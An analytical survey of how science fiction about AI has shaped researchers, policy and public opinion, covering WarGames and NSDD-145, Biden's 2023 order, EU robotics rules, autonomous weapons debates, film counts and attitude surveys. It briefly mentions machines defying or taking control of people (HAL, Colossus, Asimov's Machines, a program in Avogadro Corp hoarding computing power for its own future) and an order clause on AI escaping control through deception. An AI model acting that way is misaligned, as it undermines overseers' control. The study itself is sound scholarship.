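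The researchers found 121 relevant mentions of science fiction robots in 102 publications between 1973 and 2017, or just over two publications a year. Philosophical papers mentioned the robots more often than technical or theoretical ones, and robots' voices and ways of talking were becoming a popular subject. Most mentions were neutral or positive, and the researchers describe the dystopian side of science fiction as under-used.

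This is evidence against a crude version of the idea that computer scientists got their fears from films. It is weaker than it looks, because lovable robots are likely to be overrepresented in a list of popular ones, and a researcher may leave private worries out of a paper about speech recognition. Papers up to 2017 also predate most of the recent argument about AI risk.

Dillon's interviews suggest something similar. Her examples of fiction that helped with ethical thinking are the films of Andrei Tarkovsky, which one researcher used to think about minds, and Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*, which helped another become more ethically self-aware. Neither is an obvious warning about machines. Researchers mention *The Terminator* chiefly as something they have to deal with when they talk to the public, often by explaining why it does not represent their work. Dillon adds that such stories sometimes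 influence the researchers as well, though those who regularly reject the comparison may not notice.

The individual writings also give little evidence of how much fiction influenced these researchers. Minsky and Russell attach old tales to arguments they also make without them, Vinge lists his fiction separately from his numbered references, and Amodei bases his fears on tests of real models. People who already knew the stories may have found the arguments easier to take seriously, or harder, as Yudkowsky thought. Their own accounts don't show which happened, because none of them can say what they would have believed without the stories.

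An experiment could test a small part of fiction's influence on AI researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages and then asked them follow-up questions. One passage came from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", one from an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, and one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, chosen because it presents a vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth, a magazine article that does not mention existential risk, served as a baseline. All four are nonfiction, but the same design could include a fifth group that reads a story such as "The Evitable Conflict".

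## Science fiction in government records

Officials leave records of their decisions, which researchers usually do not. When a president or a parliament credits a story, anyone can compare the remark with earlier drafts and the policy that followed. There are only a few such cases, and in most of them the story affected how soon officials acted or which words they used, while specialists and earlier policies supplied the content.

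### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

In *WarGames* (1983), the American military puts a computer in charge of launching its missiles after too many officers fail to turn their keys in a drill. A teenager hunting for unreleased games dials into the computer from his bedroom and starts one called Global Thermonuclear War. He hangs up, but the computer keeps playing and searches for the real launch codes, which it needs to win. It is mostly obeying its programmer literally, since he gave it the aim of winning, and getting the codes is an instrumental goal. The film shows two separate failures, an outsider getting into a military computer and a computer that controls weapons pursuing the wrong aim.

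Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on the weekend it opened, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. On 8 June 1983 he described the plot to a room of cabinet members and congressmen, none of whom had seen it. The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) recounts that Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months after asking the question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on computer security.

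Many articles repeat this exchange, mostly taking it from Kaplan. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* draws on accounts from people who watched the film with Reagan, but takes his question from Kaplan's book.

The versions differ in how much they attribute to Reagan. In Kaplan's article, Reagan's quoted question ends at "really happen", and Kaplan adds, outside the quotation marks, that this meant someone breaking into sensitive computers. New America attributes both the question and the explanation to Reagan. The difference matters because the shorter question could refer to either failure in the film, the break-in or the computer that nearly starts a war.

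The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) answered the question about the break-in. In it, Reagan warns that foreign states, terrorists and criminals could intercept messages or get into computers without permission. He sets up a steering group that includes the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury, and assigns the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to look for weaknesses in government systems. The public text, from which officials removed at least one paragraph, doesn't cover what a computer may decide or who should launch missiles. The Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, published 39 years after the film, promises to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons.

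Much of the text came from a draft by the NSA. According to a routing slip attached to *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a draft in the CIA's files, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, almost twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from the NSA's draft, which already contained the steering group and the wider role for the NSA's director. The slip's author notes that adding computers would significantly change the policy's scope, and calls the NSA's new role controversial.

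Neither the slip nor the draft mentions *WarGames*. The dates fit Kaplan's account, and the addition of computers is what one would expect after Vessey's answer. But the existing directive was six years old and the NSA stood to gain authority from a broader one, so a rewrite might have come without the film. The film probably helped put computers on the president's agenda, and the NSA then drafted the policy on them.

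Legislators watched clips from *WarGames* at hearings on computer security, according to BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller*. A House subcommittee held three days of hearings in autumn 1983, and one of the first witnesses was a young hacker associated with the 414s, a group that had recently broken into government and company computers.

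In its report on the hearings, *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), a subcommittee of the House Committee on Science and Technology concluded that, contrary to *WarGames* and the press's focus on hackers and other outsiders, the greatest threat came from people with permission to use the computers. It called for better clearance procedures for federal workers, more training and a national commission. Another report that year, by the House Judiciary Committee on a computer crime bill, called the film "a realistic representation" of how a personal computer could dial and enter other machines. Legislators thus drew on the film's depiction of hacking rather than its story about a missile computer.

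The film owed some of its realism to Willis Ware, a security expert at the Rand Corporation and a government adviser. Its writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had asked him whether an outsider could really get in. Ware told the subcommittee that specialists had first raised the problem about fifteen years earlier, in the late 1960s. Reagan therefore seems to have learned about it from the film long after specialists did.

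### Joe Biden and the Entity

Forty years later, another president, Joe Biden, spent part of a weekend at Camp David watching a film about a dangerous computer. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, mentions the viewing. It was published on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed a long executive order on AI. The film was *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a sentient AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills the crew in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, watched it with Biden and said that if the president had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

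Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. Reed had not claimed that, and his remark implies that Biden was already worried. The dates support this, since Biden was discussing AI with civil society groups in San Francisco in June and the film did not open until July.

There is better evidence that other experiences shaped the order. Reed said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software turn three seconds of a person's voice into a whole fake conversation. Boak and O'Brien report that these fakes led him to make the labelling and watermarking of AI-generated material a priority, but they do not link the film to any measure. Biden also worried that scammers would phone older people using a relative's voice.

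The order also required the leading developers to share safety test results with the government. Its definition of the models covered by this requirement contains the passage closest to the film, which lists the ability to escape human control through deception. The Entity does something similar, but so does the program in *The Adolescence of P1*, and researchers had written about the danger for years. Only a draft of the order or a statement from someone who worked on it could show that the film influenced this wording. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

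### The European Parliament's robots

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) opens with Frankenstein's monster, the Greek myth of Pygmalion, the golem of Prague and the robot of Karel Čapek, "who coined the word", although it was his brother Josef who coined it. The draft, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), begins the same way. Members cite the stories only to show that people have long fantasised about intelligent machines, and do not mention that most of the stories end badly.

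A little later, members state that Asimov's Laws "must be regarded as being directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots", since nobody can convert the laws into machine code. A footnote lists the Three Laws and the Zeroth Law, which puts humanity's safety first.

Asimov's Laws are hard to transfer from robots to people. A manufacturer can follow the First Law fairly well by testing its products, as product safety rules already require. The Second Law requires a robot to obey people, and a manufacturer can at most build robots that obey. The Zeroth Law would require a company to work out what harms humanity, which Asimov's own characters could not do. A British research council had avoided this difficulty in 2011, when it published five principles of robotics. It rejected Asimov's Laws as a model because, in its view, the law should bind the humans who design and use robots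 rather than the robots.

The practical part of the resolution concerns compensation. Under a European directive of 1985, someone injured by a product had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. If a care robot learns from two years in a hospital and then drops a patient, there may be no manufacturing defect, and no single person may have been able to foresee the fall. Members suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a fund for injuries that the insurance did not cover. They also wanted a register of advanced robots and a "black box" in each to record what it did and why.

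The European Parliament's most famous suggestion about robots was that the most sophisticated ones might in the long run become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. This was the last of six options that its resolution asked the Commission, the EU's executive, to consider, and the other five concern insurance, funds and registration. Although the idea recalls *R.U.R.*, legal personhood does not imply feelings, since companies have it too. Elsewhere in the resolution, members insist that for the present responsibility must lie with a human.

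The code of conduct in the annex draws more on medical ethics than on Asimov. Its first four principles are beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, the standard list in that field. Under the code, engineers should also make a robot's actions reversible where possible, so that a user can undo a mistake.

Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to its own summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The vote did not create a law, because only the Commission could propose one. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, law and other fields wrote to the Commission to oppose electronic personhood. They thought it rested on an overvaluation of what robots could do and "a robot perception distorted by Science-Fiction". Čapek, whose robots were now part of the evidence for this charge, had made a similar one in 1935, when he complained of an "overvaluation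 of mechanics".

The letter's charge is plausible but unproven. Members had undoubtedly been thinking about fictional robots, but they said they were considering electronic personhood because of the gap in liability law. A lawyer unfamiliar with Čapek's work could have reached the same idea.

In 2020 Parliament dropped the idea, stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The Commission proposed a narrower directive on liability for AI in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. A new product liability directive of 2024, which covers software, still addressed compensation, and none of this later work relied on the story of the golem.

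### Charters that start from the Three Laws

In March 2007 South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced a Robot Ethics Charter. Reuters reported that the charter would "likely follow" Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. If it had, fiction would have supplied the rules in a government policy as well as a reason for having the policy.

The evidence that science fiction influenced the charter is weak. The ministry official whom Reuters quotes, Shim Hak-bong, speaks of national consensus and of technical and ethical limits, and Reuters itself made the prediction about Asimov. Reports also disagree about who was drafting the charter. Reuters describes twelve scientists, doctors and psychologists, while the BBC (2007) describes a team of five that included futurists and a science fiction writer. A writer on the team is a more direct route for fiction into policy than a president's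 choice of film, but membership does not show what the writer contributed.

Parts of the planned Korean charter cannot have come from Asimov's Laws. The charter was meant to protect robots from abuse by people, as well as to protect people from robots, and TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007) adds that it would set ethical standards for rebuilding and destroying robots. Asimov's Third Law requires a robot to protect itself, but no Law forbids a person to destroy one. A 2008 Korean law on promoting intelligent robots allowed the government to issue such a charter but did not require it to do so.

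Chiba University in Japan adopted its own robot charter, which also refers to the Three Laws. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, treat the Korean and Chiba charters as attempts to base real codes on Asimov's Laws, which they warn are merely a narrative device. Anyone drafting a charter could still use the stories as a checklist of issues, such as how a robot recognises a human being.

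Osawa and colleagues also cite the scholar Jennifer Robertson, who criticised the Japanese government's picture of a future with robots for repeating sexist ideas from classic science fiction. An official who imagines a household robot must also imagine a household, and may borrow the family from an old story without citing it. This kind of influence on content would be much harder to document than a footnote to Asimov, because the same ideas about families were common outside fiction.

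### Terminators and autonomous weapons

*The Terminator* has supplied much of the vocabulary for arguments about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American military, used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" for the question of whether to build weapons that decide for themselves to kill, given that an enemy might. The next year he told a Senate committee that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life. The Pentagon already had a policy on the problem when Selva named it. It had required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012, though the United States has not supported a ban on autonomous weapons.

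Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons chose a similar image when they launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. Stuart Russell, who also supports a ban, has asked journalists to stop illustrating the subject with pictures of the Terminator, because readers then assume that such weapons are still science fiction or that the danger is a machine becoming conscious and turning on people. A drone that hunts for a certain kind of vehicle kills because its owner sent it to, not because it has goals of its own, and the campaigners' main objections would apply even if it always obeyed.

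This confusion could affect a treaty, because a ban applies only to weapons that fit its definition. In talks at the United Nations in 2018, Germany treated "the ability to learn and develop self-awareness" as a necessary feature of an autonomous weapon. Britain, which opposed a ban, used a definition that required a machine to understand "higher-level intent and direction". A House of Lords committee complained that year that the British definition differed from those of most other governments. Under either definition, a ban might apply to Skynet but not to a drone that lacks these abilities. Neither government cited a film, and a state that wanted to keep its weapons would have had good reason to choose such a narrow definition anyway.

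## What counts of stories and press articles show

Measuring how often fictional machines turn on their makers requires a large set of stories, chosen without regard to how the machines in them behave. People who discuss AI often say that fiction mostly shows such revolts. Goode (2018) makes a scholarly version of this claim in *Life, but not as we know it*, writing that futures with highly intelligent machines are "typically" settings for a machine uprising. His examples include *R.U.R.*, *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, with a few friendly exceptions such as WALL-E. He calls his discussion selective, and a selection of famous uprisings cannot show how common uprisings are.

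### Ascher's survey of 1962

Marcia Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College in New York, looked at a larger set of stories in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962), written for the magazine *Computers and Automation*. She found some in which machines dominate people or help to destroy them, but thought they were not in the majority. More of the stories emphasised people's responsibility to do their own creative thinking, decide whether to use computers for good or evil, and take care over instructions. In one example of literal obedience, a railway falls into confusion because somebody left a small detail out of a computer's program.

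Ascher gave no tallies, so her "majority" is an impression. Her bibliography lists 28 works of fiction. Eight of them first appeared in *Astounding*, where Campbell preferred stories about clever problems to stories about menacing robots. Six had appeared in *Computers and Automation*, whose readers worked with computers and might not have enjoyed stories with computers as villains. Her list also omits "A Logic Named Joe" and "The Evitable Conflict", in which computers do things that nobody asked them to do.

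She thought that stories of machines turning on their makers had become less common, and her main examples date from 1872, the 1890s and 1926. She offered two explanations. One was that she had left out robots and looked only at computers, which usually cannot move around. For the other, she quoted the anthologist Groff Conklin, who believed that writers' wide adoption of Asimov's Laws had strengthened the idea of the robot as a servant that does not rebel.

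Conklin's explanation therefore applies to stories that Ascher did not survey. The Laws plausibly helped, but they cannot have started the change, because magazines were printing stories about sympathetic robots before Asimov wrote any. The decline did not last. Jones published *Colossus* four years after Ascher's article, and HAL appeared two years later.

### Kinds of fear and kinds of machine

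A story can be gloomy about machines without containing a revolt. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, both fiction and nonfiction, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- much longer lives, and the fear of losing one's identity;
- a life free of work, and the fear of becoming redundant;
- machines that fulfil people's desires, and the fear that people will no longer need one another;
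- power over others, and the fear that the machines will turn against their owners.

Control connects the two halves of each pair. Only the last fear is about an uprising. Forster's "The Machine Stops" is as bleak as most stories about robot rebellions, but it belongs mainly under the second and third fears, because its people have grown feeble and live apart. Anyone who remembers it as a story about machines turning on people has probably confused a bad outcome with a hostile machine.

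The balance of four hopes and four fears comes from the way Cave and Dihal built their scheme. It does not mean that half of the works were hopeful, or that a quarter of the fearful ones were about uprisings. (A later survey of the British public, *Scary Robots* (2019), turned the eight categories into statements for people to judge.)

Osawa and colleagues classified 115 fictional AIs and robots, dating from 1912 to 2019. Seven members of Japan's association of science fiction writers, six of them critics, helped to choose the machines. Of the 115, 93 first appeared in novels and only seven in films. Two experts rated each machine on a five-point scale from 0 to 1 for qualities such as friendliness to humans, consciousness and ability to learn. Their ratings agreed closely (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). A statistical procedure then grouped machines with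 similar ratings.

| Type | Number | Average friendliness | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like characters | 46 | 0.84 | Astro Boy, robots in *I, Robot* |
| Helpers, such as vehicles | 26 | 0.56 | HAL |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.82 | Skynet, Wintermute |
| Simple machines | 18 | 0.58 | the robot in "The Mechanical Mice" |

The average over all 115 is about 0.73, well toward the friendly end. Even the group that contains Skynet scores 0.82. But scores vary widely within each group, and the differences in friendliness between groups are small enough that chance could explain them.

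These figures are strong evidence against the idea that fictional machines are nearly all enemies. But Osawa and colleagues did not count revolts, and a machine's friendliness is a poor guide to whether it takes control. Asimov's Machines would presumably score as friendly, although they quietly take over the world's economy. The selection rules also limit what the average can show. The experts looked for variety, social impact and originality, and when several machines were alike they kept only the original, so a hundred imitations of *R.U.R.* would add nothing to the total. This is a sensible way to map the range of machines that writers have imagined, but it cannot show which plot is most common because it leaves out repetition.

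### Counting films

For *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (2025), Peiro, Loup and Aroles searched the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) for films about robots and AI. They found 113 and collected 565 pages of plot synopses. A program called Alceste divided the text into short passages and grouped those that used similar words. It classified 73 per cent of the text into six groups, which the researchers then named.

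| Group | Share of classified text | Typical films |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | 27% | the *Terminator* series, *RoboCop* |
| Support | 22% | the *Star Wars* series |
| Relationship | 17% | *Blade Runner*, *Ghost in the Shell* |
| Production | 14% | *Interstellar*, *Sunshine* |
| Rule | 12% | the *Matrix* trilogy |
| Institution | 8% | *Colossus*, *WarGames*, *2001* |

The 27 per cent figure for machines as the enemy is a share of the synopsis text, not of films about AI, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more than a film with a short one. The program sorts the text by vocabulary, and the words most typical of the antagonist group include "grab", "door", "shoot" and "truck", so the group consists mainly of chases and gunfights. "Rebel" is typical of the support group, because in *Star Wars* the rebels are the heroes and the robots help them.

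HAL and Colossus both defy the people they work for, yet their films are in the smallest group because their synopses are full of words such as "computer", "president" and "military". Adding the rule and institution groups to the antagonist group raises the hostile share to 47 per cent. Adding the relationship group as well, because it contains the escaped replicants of *Blade Runner*, raises it to 64 per cent. The same synopses can therefore support or contradict the claim that machines mostly turn against people, depending on which groups are counted as hostile. The search was also loose enough to include *The Imitation Game*, a film about Turing's codebreaking.

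Film dialogue can also be studied, and Gabriel Recchia, then at Cambridge, did so using a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) reports the main result, that control, or the loss of it, recurs in films about AI. Unlike synopses, subtitles do not depend on a writer's judgment of what was important. But they leave out anything that happens in silence, including HAL's murder of the sleeping crew. Control is also a broader theme than revolt, since a film in which two governments fight over an obedient machine would be full of talk about who controls it.

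The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, based its report on four workshops held with a research centre at Cambridge and attended by more than 150 experts. They concluded that popular portrayals in the English-speaking West tend to be either exaggeratedly optimistic or melodramatically pessimistic. They based this conclusion on informed judgment, not a count of portrayals.

In an informal count on the website Fictionphile, Jason Boyd sorted 157 films by how they end. The most common outcome was "Threat Averted", not "Full Doom", and "No Doom" was also very common. Boyd concludes that films are less pessimistic than they feel. But a film in which a computer tries to kill everyone and fails can end happily and still show a machine turning on people. The count shows that people usually win, but it doesn't establish whether machines usually attack.

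Science fiction as a whole may have become darker since the 1950s, so a rise in hostile machines over the same period might reflect a general change in the genre rather than a new fear of AI. The Pudding's *who killed the world?* (2024) used the language model GPT-4o to answer questions about the plots of the 200 science fiction films and television shows from each decade since the 1950s with the most votes on IMDb. A journalist checked samples of the answers by hand. In the 1950s, most stories took place in a world like the audience's own, and the heroes dealt with whatever threatened it. Recent stories are much more likely to begin in a world that people have already damaged, with great inequality and suffering. Telling a change in the genre from a new fear of AI would require comparing films about AI with other science fiction of the same years.

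Journalists have noticed a similar mood in 2026. *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian* (Chow, 2026) describes a "slew" of films about tech villains. Such films are uncertain evidence about how fiction portrays machines, because the villain may run a technology company in a story that has no disobedient machine.

### Japan and other countries

Most of this evidence comes from American and British works, which are usually contrasted with Japanese ones. According to the Royal Society, people in Britain most often use the Terminator to portray intelligent machines, while people in Japan use Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. Japanese fiction also tends to give AI a body, but more often presents it as a friend or tool than as a servant or slave. Astro Boy, who appeared in comics from 1952 to 1968, is a friendly hero. Tetsujin-28, from 1956, is a remote-controlled robot with no will of its own.

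Comparing Doraemon with the Terminator is weak evidence for the popular contrast between friendly Japanese robots and hostile American ones, because Doraemon is a character for children and the Terminator is a killer in films for adults. WALL-E would be a fairer American match for Doraemon, and that comparison would show almost no difference.

Osawa and colleagues' sample could provide a better test, since it includes 55 Japanese and 52 American works, but they compare friendliness between types of machine, not between countries. Some of the Japanese works they describe are not reassuring. In Satoshi Hase's *Beatless*, AI runs much of society, predicts what people will do, and manipulates them through attractive humanlike robots. They place a machine from Kobo Abe's *Inter Ice Age 4* among the simple machines, whose inflexibility often damages society. Osawa and colleagues also warn that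 their choices may reflect their Japanese background, and that American science fiction strongly influences Japan's. If it does, the two traditions are not independent and would be hard to separate even with a careful count.

Hollywood's reach creates the same difficulty in Europe. Peiro and colleagues cite figures showing that American productions hold 69 per cent of the European film market. A French or Polish viewer may well have learned about rebellious machines from the same films as an American. Eastern European writers had their own ideas, but these follow no obvious regional pattern. Čapek's robots revolt, Dneprov's crabs evolve and Lem's GOLEM loses interest in war. Three authors would also be too few to establish a pattern.

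### Why famous works count for more

The *Terminator* series shows how much a count depends on the choice of works. It counts once under the rule that Osawa and colleagues used, but six times in a list of films. A count meant to measure what audiences have seen should include it once for every viewing, which would give it more weight than hundreds of obscure novels.

A plot's share of films can differ greatly from its share of viewings. Suppose that machines revolt in 20 of 100 films about AI, and that each of those 20 reaches 50 million people while each of the other 80 reaches 5 million. The revolt films would then account for 1,000 million of 1,400 million viewings, or 71 per cent, despite being only a fifth of the films.

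Some evidence suggests that real films follow this pattern. Boyd found that some of the most iconic films end in "Full Doom", though it is not the usual ending. In *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, Valdivia Alonso (2026) studied only well-known films, nine with at least 200,000 votes each on IMDb, and linked the dystopian classics of live-action cinema to pessimism about technology. Nine films are too few for percentages, and votes reflect the enthusiasm of IMDb's users as well as the size of the audience. Still, the most famous films are probably a better guide than the average film to what people expect of AI.

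Fame also tends to reinforce itself. The Royal Society points out that studios choose films by looking at what has sold before, so one success leads to several more of the same kind. Conflict helps too, because a perfect world makes a dull story. People also meet the most famous machines outside the cinema. Goode notes that journalists use Skynet both to dramatise the dangers of AI and to mock people who worry about them, and either use keeps the name familiar to readers who have never seen the films.

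None of this has much to do with whether a story is accurate. In an informal exercise, *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (Yu, 2026) scored well-known stories on 15 features of how AI has actually developed: five about how people built it, six about what it can do, and four about how people use and pay for it. Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) came first with 65 out of 100, because it describes years of patient teaching followed by the collapse of the company that sold the product. Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) came fourth. Yu was impressed by a scene in which a computer learns what is funny from two people's ratings of its jokes, which resembles how companies now train models on human feedback.

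The scores are one person's opinion, and a different list of features would produce a different winner. None of the 15 features covers whether the machine obeys, so a story's score does not depend on how accurately it portrays machines with their own goals. In William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* (2011), which came fifth, a program for improving emails gathers computing power to protect its own future. The novel scored mostly for its use of data and its picture of a software business.

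### The press

Newspapers and magazines have also shaped the image of AI, and some of their contributors were AI researchers. In 1993 the computer scientist C. Dianne Martin argued that journalists had created the popular idea of the computer as an awesome thinking machine, through misleading metaphors and exaggeration, while computer scientists tried to correct it. Natale and Ballatore (2020), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, disagree. They found that many of the boldest statements came from researchers. They identified 1,240 relevant articles in *Scientific American* and about 600 in *New Scientist*, from the 1950s to the mid-1970s, and read about 100 from each magazine closely.

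Researchers often described machines in words normally used for people and animals. In 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter suggested that the engineers who designed large computing machines had copied their own brains without realising it. In 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny wrote that one could imagine a mechanical counterpart for every human activity. Journalists used such language too, as when *New Scientist* ran a 1971 article about a Japanese robot with a sense of touch under a headline saying that it had "real feeling".

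Researchers and other experts also responded to doubts about the AI of the time by promising future advances. One contributor to *New Scientist* wrote in 1964 that a single computer would "without doubt" control traffic in the busier parts of cities within twenty years. A 1960 article suggested that AI might help to cure cancer, reasoning that cancer could be thought of as an error in a control system. Readers of these magazines could come to expect thinking machines without reading novels about them.

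Some scientists were sceptical from the beginning. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a machine as complex as the brain, built from the vacuum tubes of the time, would need a skyscraper to hold it and the power of Niagara to run it. Natale and Ballatore argue that such criticism helped to keep the idea alive, because controversy attracts attention. They may be right, but their theory is hard to test, since both praise and attacks would support it. They also chose the most relevant articles to read, so their work shows that researchers made these promises but can't tell us what share of articles contained them.

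Thinking machines in these magazines were usually helpers that directed traffic, played chess or diagnosed disease. The writers worried more about whether the machines would work than whether they would obey. Researchers' promises can explain why people expected machines to become intelligent, but the belief that intelligent machines would have their own plans needs another explanation, such as fiction or the warnings of Wiener and Good.

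In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz measured the tone of AI coverage in the *New York Times* over thirty years. They found that discussion of AI increased sharply after 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Worries about ethics, jobs and losing control of AI grew in the later years, but so did hopes for medicine and education. The overall optimism suggests that films about killer robots did not determine how journalists wrote about AI.

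Fast and Horvitz studied one American newspaper, over a period that ends before ChatGPT. A tabloid might well have been gloomier. The Royal Society suggested that research on the British press could look for differences between tabloids and broadsheets. It also observed that British newspapers and websites often illustrate articles on AI safety with the Terminator. Fast and Horvitz analysed only words, so they would have counted a hopeful article as hopeful even if it appeared under a picture of the Terminator.

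## What surveys, interviews and experiments show about the public

A picture of the Terminator above a hopeful article about AI might frighten readers, amuse them or have no effect. Researchers can't tell which by counting such pictures, so they have asked people what they believe and, in a few cases, given them a story and measured the result. Surveys cover the most people, while interviews better show how people use fiction when they think about AI.

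### Which futures people recognise and fear

For *Scary Robots*, Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and the BBC's Kate Coughlan surveyed 1,078 people in Britain online and weighted the answers to match the population. They gave respondents a short statement of each of Cave and Dihal's four hopes and four fears. Respondents said whether they had heard the idea in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it, and whether they thought it would come true. The last two questions used ten-point scales, and the table counts only the three highest and three lowest scores on each scale.

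| AI might... | Heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| strengthen the military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| make people over-reliant and replace them | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| make computers more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
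| become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

The researchers write that most respondents thought the first four were likely, but for each of the four, fewer than half called it likely, though more called it likely than unlikely. Only about a fifth expected more powerful computers to affect them personally in their lifetime.

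The researchers label the fourth statement "Uprising", but it does not mention computers attacking anyone or wanting anything. A person could agree with it because computers already calculate faster than people, or because people depend on them more every year, as Butler's treatise predicted. The 30 per cent figure therefore does not measure how many Britons expect a revolt. None of the eight statements mentions computers setting their own goals.

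The survey has little evidence about where these ideas came from. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots but only 14, about 2 per cent, mentioned fiction. The title they gave most often was Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, which contains the words in the question. This is weak evidence against the influence of fiction, because people were asked how they would describe AI to a friend, not where they had learned about it.

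Among people in higher social grades, 47 per cent had heard that computers might become more powerful than people, compared with 39 per cent in lower grades. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the Terminator pictures in tabloids to spread the idea among less well-off readers.

### Why viewing and belief go together

Other surveys compare people's attitudes with how much science fiction they watch. In 2015 Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed 1,541 American adults. According to Pintér, those who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, and the link was moderately strong even after Liang and Lee allowed for demographic differences.

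Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, asked 379 adults aged 60 to 86 to list up to three films they remembered with a robot in them. People who listed more films were less anxious about robots, and this seemed to hold even when the robots were threatening. Everyone listed at least one film, so the study compares people who remembered one film with people who remembered two or three. It cannot show how either group differs from people who remember none.

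Penn State's announcement, *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, quotes Waddell as saying that recalling more portrayals "actually led to more positive attitudes". A single survey cannot establish that recall caused the attitudes. Film memories may reduce anxiety, but people who already like robots may also watch more robot films or remember them better. Another factor, such as a general interest in technology, may cause both the recall and the positive attitudes.

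Even if films have no effect on anybody, heavy viewers of science fiction may feel more at ease with robots than light viewers do, because technology enthusiasts may watch more of it. In an invented example, 1,000 people include 500 enthusiasts, of whom 400 watch a lot of science fiction, and 500 others, of whom 100 do. Whatever they watch, 70 per cent of the enthusiasts and 30 per cent of the others feel at ease with robots. Among the 500 heavy viewers, 280 enthusiasts and 30 others feel at ease, or 62 per cent. Among the 500 light viewers, 70 enthusiasts and 120 others do, or 38 per cent. A survey would therefore find a difference of 24 percentage points.

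Researchers can correct for a third factor if they have measured it. Liang and Lee corrected for demographic characteristics, but these don't capture temperament, and an anxious person may enjoy frightening films. Following the same people for years would at least show whether the viewing or the fear came first. Pintér found no such studies in the research he reviewed.

Where researchers recruit people can also affect the results. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reports preliminary results from questioning visitors to a London cinema event who had met a robot that copied their facial expressions. Those who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes to robots. But people who go to a film event and stop to play with a robot probably already like both films and robots.

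In a national American survey, which Pintér also describes, Paul Brewer and colleagues found no overall link between watching science fiction and supporting AI. Fans who followed technology news supported AI more, while fans who often discussed technology supported it less. These differences could cancel out in an average, so a survey could find no overall effect even if fiction influences many people.

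Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, looked at whether people think films are realistic. They showed clips from films such as *Terminator 2*, *2001* and *Her* to focus groups at the University of Texas, then used the discussions to write questions for a survey of 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. People who thought entertainment media depict AI realistically were more likely to imagine AI as an apocalyptic robot or an emotional partner than as a surveillance tool or a threat to jobs.

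The direction of cause is especially doubtful here. Someone who already expects killer robots will naturally find a film about them realistic, so the two answers would be correlated even if people had learned nothing from films. Respondents were not especially frightened overall. Most were optimistic about the future of AI, and few thought it could feel emotion.

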